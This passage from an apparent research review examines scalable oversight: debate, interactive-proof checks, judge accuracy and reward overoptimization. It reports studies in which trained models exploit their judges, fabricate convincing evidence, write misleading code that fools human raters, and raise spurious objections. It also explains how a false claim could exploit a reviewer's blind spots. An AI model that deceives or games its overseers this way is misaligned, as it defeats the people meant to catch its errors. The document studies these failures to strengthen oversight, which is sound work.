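| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, debate cut the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points and barely changed the false-negative rate, so J rose by about the same amount. In Rad and colleagues' model of training, a higher J means faster learning.

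Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. With gpt-oss-20B, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judge was therefore mainly adopting a better model's verdict after a single objection. This is useful for labeling answers, but it is not enough for the theorems, which require an accurate judge even when one debater is dishonest. The critics in this experiment could choose either side and had not been trained to win.

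### A guarantee for judges whose advisers may agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace debate with a discussion in which two AI advisers look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. They prove that a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with this method as with debate if the advisers are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

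The proof makes two assumptions about the judge, each with a small failure rate:

- If the advisers agree, the judge gives their shared answer with probability at least 1 − ε_agr.
- If they still differ, the judge gives one of their two answers with probability at least 1 − ε_dis.

Neither of these quantities depends on the true answer, although both look like error rates. For example, a judge that copies a wrong shared answer fully satisfies the first assumption. The probability that the judge picks the right side of a dispute is a separate quantity, which is one half for a judge with no ability and never falls as ability increases.

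The experiments estimate both failure rates using 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one adviser was right at the start. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers came to agree in 607 cases, and the judge adopted their answer in 605 of them. In the 12 cases where they still disagreed, the judge always chose one of their two answers. That puts ε_agr at about 0.3%, but 12 cases are too few to rule out an ε_dis as high as 22%.

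The judge was right on about 59% of questions with one pair of advisers and 68% with the other, which implies that more than 200 of the shared answers it adopted were wrong. It accepted nearly every shared answer, right or wrong, so J was close to zero.

Averaged over two judges, accuracy was 62.1% with the new method and 49.2% with debate. On these questions, choosing at random between the advisers' first answers would give 50%, and always following the better adviser in each pair would give 64.6%. The new method improved on debate because the advisers often agreed on the correct answer themselves, not because the judge supervised them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally reliable and follow instructions, and they acknowledge that the advisers could agree on a wrong answer.

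The measurements also don't support the calibration condition. The proof bounds an adviser's error rate by 4β, where β is the average squared difference between its stated confidence in the correct answer and the outcome (1 if it chooses that answer, 0 if not). Weighting the published scores by how often each kind of move occurred gives a β between 0.24 and 0.27 for all four advisers. An adviser that always stated 50% would score 0.25. The bound is therefore about 100%, so it barely limits the error rate.

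### A guarantee stated in error rates per check

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put the reviewer's mistakes into the theorem. A person reviews one model's claim through a series of checks, rejects it if any check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass. The guarantee against false claims depends on two rates that each application must supply:

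- **q** is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- **c** is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly.

If both rates are the same in every round, then after n checks

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]^n

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a·c)^n

where a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate response. The first bound holds however the model adapts its answers.

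Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time (q = 0.5), an honest model always responds adequately (a = 1), and the reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim.

| c | Checks needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 84% | 6 | 3.8% | 35% |
| 70% | 7 | 4.9% | 8% |

The 84% in the third row is the accuracy of human judges in Michael and colleagues' debates. Carrying out one check is a different task from judging a whole debate and should often be easier. But if people were no more reliable at it, the theorem would guarantee acceptance for only about a third of true claims.

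Weak checks make this worse. In one of the paper's examples, an organizer checks randomly chosen requirements from the 100 that a conference schedule must meet. If only one requirement fails, q is 0.99. With c = 0.9, reaching the 5% target takes 332 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is less than one in a trillion.

The rate c also has to hold after every possible dialogue, including one in which the model presents accurate information in a confusing way, so a high average isn't enough. If a reviewer carries out 95% of checks correctly but always misreads time zones, a false claim can depend on exactly the entries that contain time zones. The effective value of c is then zero, and passed checks are no evidence for the claim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a success rate averaged over people or tasks can't establish the bound, and that nobody has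 yet tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably.

Their simulations used AI models instead of people and had no prescribed checks, so they estimate neither rate. They do show how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the difficulty of the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to two sets of expert-level questions. The counts below cover first answers that Haiku accepted unchanged.

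| Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | +0.52 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder) | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | −0.07 |

On the harder questions, the judge was slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, though a difference that small could be chance. Haiku did better against deliberate deception on GPQA, where it accepted only 6% of the wrong answers that the experimenters told Sonnet to defend, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model. Sonnet's own mistakes may have been harder to catch because they came from the questions that were hardest for it.

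### Debaters trained against the judge

Nearly all these experiments used questions with known answers because researchers needed the answers to score the judges. Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, such as whether a research plan is sound, and judges' accuracy in these experiments may not carry over to such questions. The results also don't estimate ε, the fraction of human answers that are wrong in the UK AISI protocol, because they come from whole debates on questions the experimenters chose.

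In most of the studies, the debaters were people or ordinary models following instructions, so those judges never saw the arguments that debaters produce after long training to win their judge's approval. These arguments are called the induced distribution.

A few researchers have trained debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played the solver and a critic that tried to show the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic received the rest. The judge stayed fixed, and training never used the true answers.

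Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. Adding a critic kept that correlation stable for much longer and held accuracy near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

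This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a judge during training. But the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only about half of each batch to solutions, so slower training of the solver could account for some of the delay in exploitation.

The result also depended on limiting the length of the critic's responses. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer responses and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. In a related experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably end with the players exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players. They add that a word limit can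 also keep an honest critic from explaining a real mistake clearly.

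## Measured judge accuracy and how it changes under training

Published accuracy figures for judges usually come from fixed test sets, while the theorems need error rates on the induced distribution.

### Agreement between judges

People can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students with programming experience decide whether programs were correct. Different students' ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with actual correctness, measured by whether the program passed a full set of unit tests. If the students' mistakes were independent, the correlation between their ratings would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The much higher figure means they tended to misjudge the same programs.

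AI judges share mistakes too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six leading models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, and found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of judges from different companies, so the six judges were equivalent to only about 1.9 independent ones. Adding five open-weight models, which shared fewer errors with the first group, raised that number to 3.8.

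With preferences, researchers can often measure only agreement. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared five recent AI judges with human preference labels. The judges matched 75–76% of the labels in HelpSteer2 and 58–61% in SHP, which uses Reddit votes. On a third dataset, MT-Human, reweighting raised agreement from 63–73% to 80–81%. Such a large gain suggests that many of the original disagreements came from different standards for what makes a response better, rather than from mistakes by the judges.

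### Scores on judge benchmarks

Some benchmarks score judges against correct answers instead. In RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), a judge usually picks the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The top model in 2025, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at rejecting off-topic responses but only 66.3% at checking whether responses followed precise instructions, such as not using a certain letter.

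JudgeBench has 620 response pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes the benchmark's standard as objective correctness. The table shows results from *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) for both benchmarks.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.5% | 61.1% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 50.0% |

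In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report 78.0% on JudgeBench for a judge their own company built, and 74.4% for a Skywork model of the same series and size as the one in the table. Papers use different test items and averaging methods, so gaps of a few points between papers mean little.

These scores measure ranking, but Rad and colleagues' theorem depends on the true- and false-positive rates. Suppose a judge gives every correct answer a score of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8. It ranks every pair correctly, but if training accepts any answer that scores above 0.5, it accepts everything, so both rates are 1 and J is zero.

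*OSReward* (2026) tested 27 AI judges on records of agents operating computers, and separately reports the share of successes each judge accepted and the share of failures it caught. J is the sum of these shares minus 1. A judge that accepts 85% of successes and catches 70% of failures has J = 0.55 on those records.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Before training starts, a judge's accuracy can drop because the policy writes differently from the models in the test set. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" preferences.

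| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |

The reward model that was most accurate on the dataset's responses (last row) was the least accurate on the policy's, at only 9 percentage points better than guessing. The usual test measures accuracy on the dataset's responses, so someone using it to choose a judge would have picked this model.

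Benchmark scores predict how well a judge performs in some uses. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from one policy. Across the reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. Choosing among 16 responses keeps the output close to what the policy already writes.

Benchmark scores were less useful for reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results if they came from the same model lineage as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Top-scoring reward models from a different lineage often failed to improve the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original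 RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

### Why a more accurate judge can teach more slowly

Accuracy on pairs ignores how far apart the judge's scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

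(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is over the starting policy's responses, averaged over prompts. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. A judge that scores them 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, while one that scores them 0.50 and 0.51, saving its extreme scores for responses that the policy almost never writes, has a variance of 0.000025. Both rank the pair correctly, but the lower bound on training time is about 22 times larger for the second judge.

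They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in this proof scores one good response much higher than all others, so the policy quickly learns to give that response, even though the model misranks nearly everything else.

In experiments with the Pythia policy, a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised true quality more slowly than several less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the learned reward models. After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate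 and slow.

The advantage of a less accurate judge may not last. In longer runs with learned reward models, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. A useful judge needs both variance, which affects how fast the policy moves, and accuracy, which affects whether it moves in a good direction.

### Over-optimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard measurements of over-optimization. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human labelers and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao et al. trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

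Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed these curves:

choosing the best of n responses: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Beyond that, stronger selection by the proxy makes the chosen responses worse, and at d = 5 they would be no better than the starting policy's. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for n up to 60,000.

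Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline came later and was more gradual. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point.

The decline also indicates what kind of error the proxies made. Suppose a proxy's score is the sum of the true score and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy's score is then real, so more optimization never lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore inferred that the proxies made a different kind of error, most likely because they became less reliable on responses unlike those they had learned from.

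In this setup the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the curves measure only the damage from learning a correct judge imperfectly. Mistakes in the labels would add to that damage. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of true quality. Correcting for response length didn't help and may have made over-optimization worse.

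Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in average quality is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

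where p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. If p = 1 and K isn't the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this bound by only 37%. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3, so letting the policy move beyond a divergence of 13.3 can't raise the bound any further and risks over-optimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, curves based on √(log M) and log M explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in peak quality, so the data hardly distinguish them. Both fit far better than curves based on √M or M. The √(log M) curve still explained about 95% of the variation when random noise reversed a third of the labels. As with the DPO theorems, this shows tolerance only of random error. They didn't test labels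 with a consistent bias.

### Human raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured the error rates of human judges before and after training models to win approval. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another of the same size wrote programs. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests, because raters in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

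New raters then judged the models' work, with three minutes per reading question and ten per program. The false-positive rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise in those rates.

| Training reward | False-positive rate before | After | Share of all verdicts wrong before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
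| Reading, from people's verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than a coin flip. Their approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, while the programs' correctness barely improved. The raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

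On the reading questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test the raters wrote. The models learned to mislead people by training against imitations of them, with no human in the training loop. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

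The models were small, and the raters had little time. The raters' error rates on the reading questions were high even before training, so people with more time might do better both before and after it. But the rise in error rates is strong evidence that a human error rate measured before training can't be assumed to hold for the trained model.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts this effect for AI-written safety research, where training for approval leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers miss. The paper argues for the effect but doesn't measure it, and Wen and colleagues' results support it on a small scale. The paper adds that later experiments expose such mistakes in most fields, but an overlooked error in a safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds it.

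### Tracking a judge during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor followed an AI judge through a whole training run. The 26-billion-parameter judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and this probability was the reward. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 mathematics problems. They also graded each of the policy's 25,600 answers against an answer key, but neither the judge nor the training used those grades.

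The main question was whether the judge stayed well calibrated. Throughout this run, the judge was slightly too cautious, with an average stated probability 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

A second run used only the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge was overconfident on these problems. Its stated probability that an answer was correct averaged 0.28, but 17% of the answers were correct. If a probability above one half counts as acceptance, the judge accepted about 65% of correct answers and 9–10% of wrong ones. J was therefore about 0.55, but wrong answers were so common that they made up around 40% of those accepted. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose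 to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key.

The overconfidence doesn't seem to come from over-optimization, because the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted didn't grow during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute it to calibrating the judge on problems of mixed difficulty and then switching to much harder ones. They expect that recalibrating on about a hundred labeled hard problems would fix it, but they haven't tested this.

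In Zhou's hidden-answer audit, a model graded itself and false positives rose sharply. The rate may have stayed stable here because the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, or because the runs were short, at 50 and 100 steps. Each setting had one run, all training was in mathematics, and the company was testing its own product.

### A measurement that would match a theorem

To find out whether a judge meets a theorem's conditions, developers could repeat the following in every round of training:

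1. Sample new answers from the current policy, on prompts from the training distribution.
2. Have the judge grade them exactly as it does in training.
3. Check the same answers against a source of truth that the judge never sees and the training never uses.
4. Report the true-positive and false-positive rates separately, with the number of answers behind each.

The number of wrong answers needed to estimate a false-positive rate f to within a margin w, at 95% confidence, is

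n = 1.96² · f(1 − f) / w²

The required sample is largest when f = 0.5, where a margin of 3 points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070, wrong answers. If the policy is right 80% of the time, developers need to sample about 5,300 answers to get that many. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, where 83% of the answers were wrong, about five training steps would produce enough wrong answers.

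The formula treats the answers as independent, but several answers to one problem often contain the same mistake. With eight wrong answers per problem and a correlation of 0.5 between the verdicts on them, the required sample size rises 4.5-fold, to about 4,800. Comparing two rounds also takes more data, since two rates each accurate to within 3 points give a difference accurate only to within about 4.2.

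A judge with an average J of 0.55 could still have a negative J on some problems, which is the kind of failure that matters most. Developers should therefore also report the rates for each type of problem, using a separate sample of about 1,070 for each type.

For methods that learn from comparisons, such as Direct Nash Optimization, the corresponding test pairs an answer from the new policy with one from the old policy. It then compares the new policy's win rate according to the judge with its true win rate.

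All these figures describe the current policy, but an improvement theorem is about the next one. If the judge stays fixed and the next policy is within a total variation distance δ of the current one, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted can rise by at most δ. If that share is 5% now and δ is 0.02, it can't exceed 7% in the next round. A KL divergence of 0.0008 or less guarantees a distance within 0.02, but a divergence of 0.02 only guarantees a distance within 0.1, so the limit is useful only for small steps.

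### When nobody knows the true answer

For a research plan or a safety assessment, there is nothing to check against in step 3. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests two kinds of stand-in. One is a task that experts can grade but non-expert judges find hard. The other is research finished after the model's training data ends, so that people know the result but the model doesn't. Both give real error rates, but only for the stand-in task, so developers would have to argue that the judge is about as accurate on the real task.

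Another of its proposals is to have an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers and count how many the reviewers catch. The test is easy to score because whoever runs it knows where the errors are, but planted errors may differ from the ones that training produces. Another team had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and one kind of detector almost perfectly separated its good programs from its bad ones. When Wen and colleagues tried that kind of detector on programs from their own approval-trained model, it did little better than guessing.

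Disagreement between two judges also sets a minimum for the sum of their error rates. If they reach opposite verdicts on 20% of answers, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 20%. Agreement does not set a maximum, because both judges can be wrong about the same answers.
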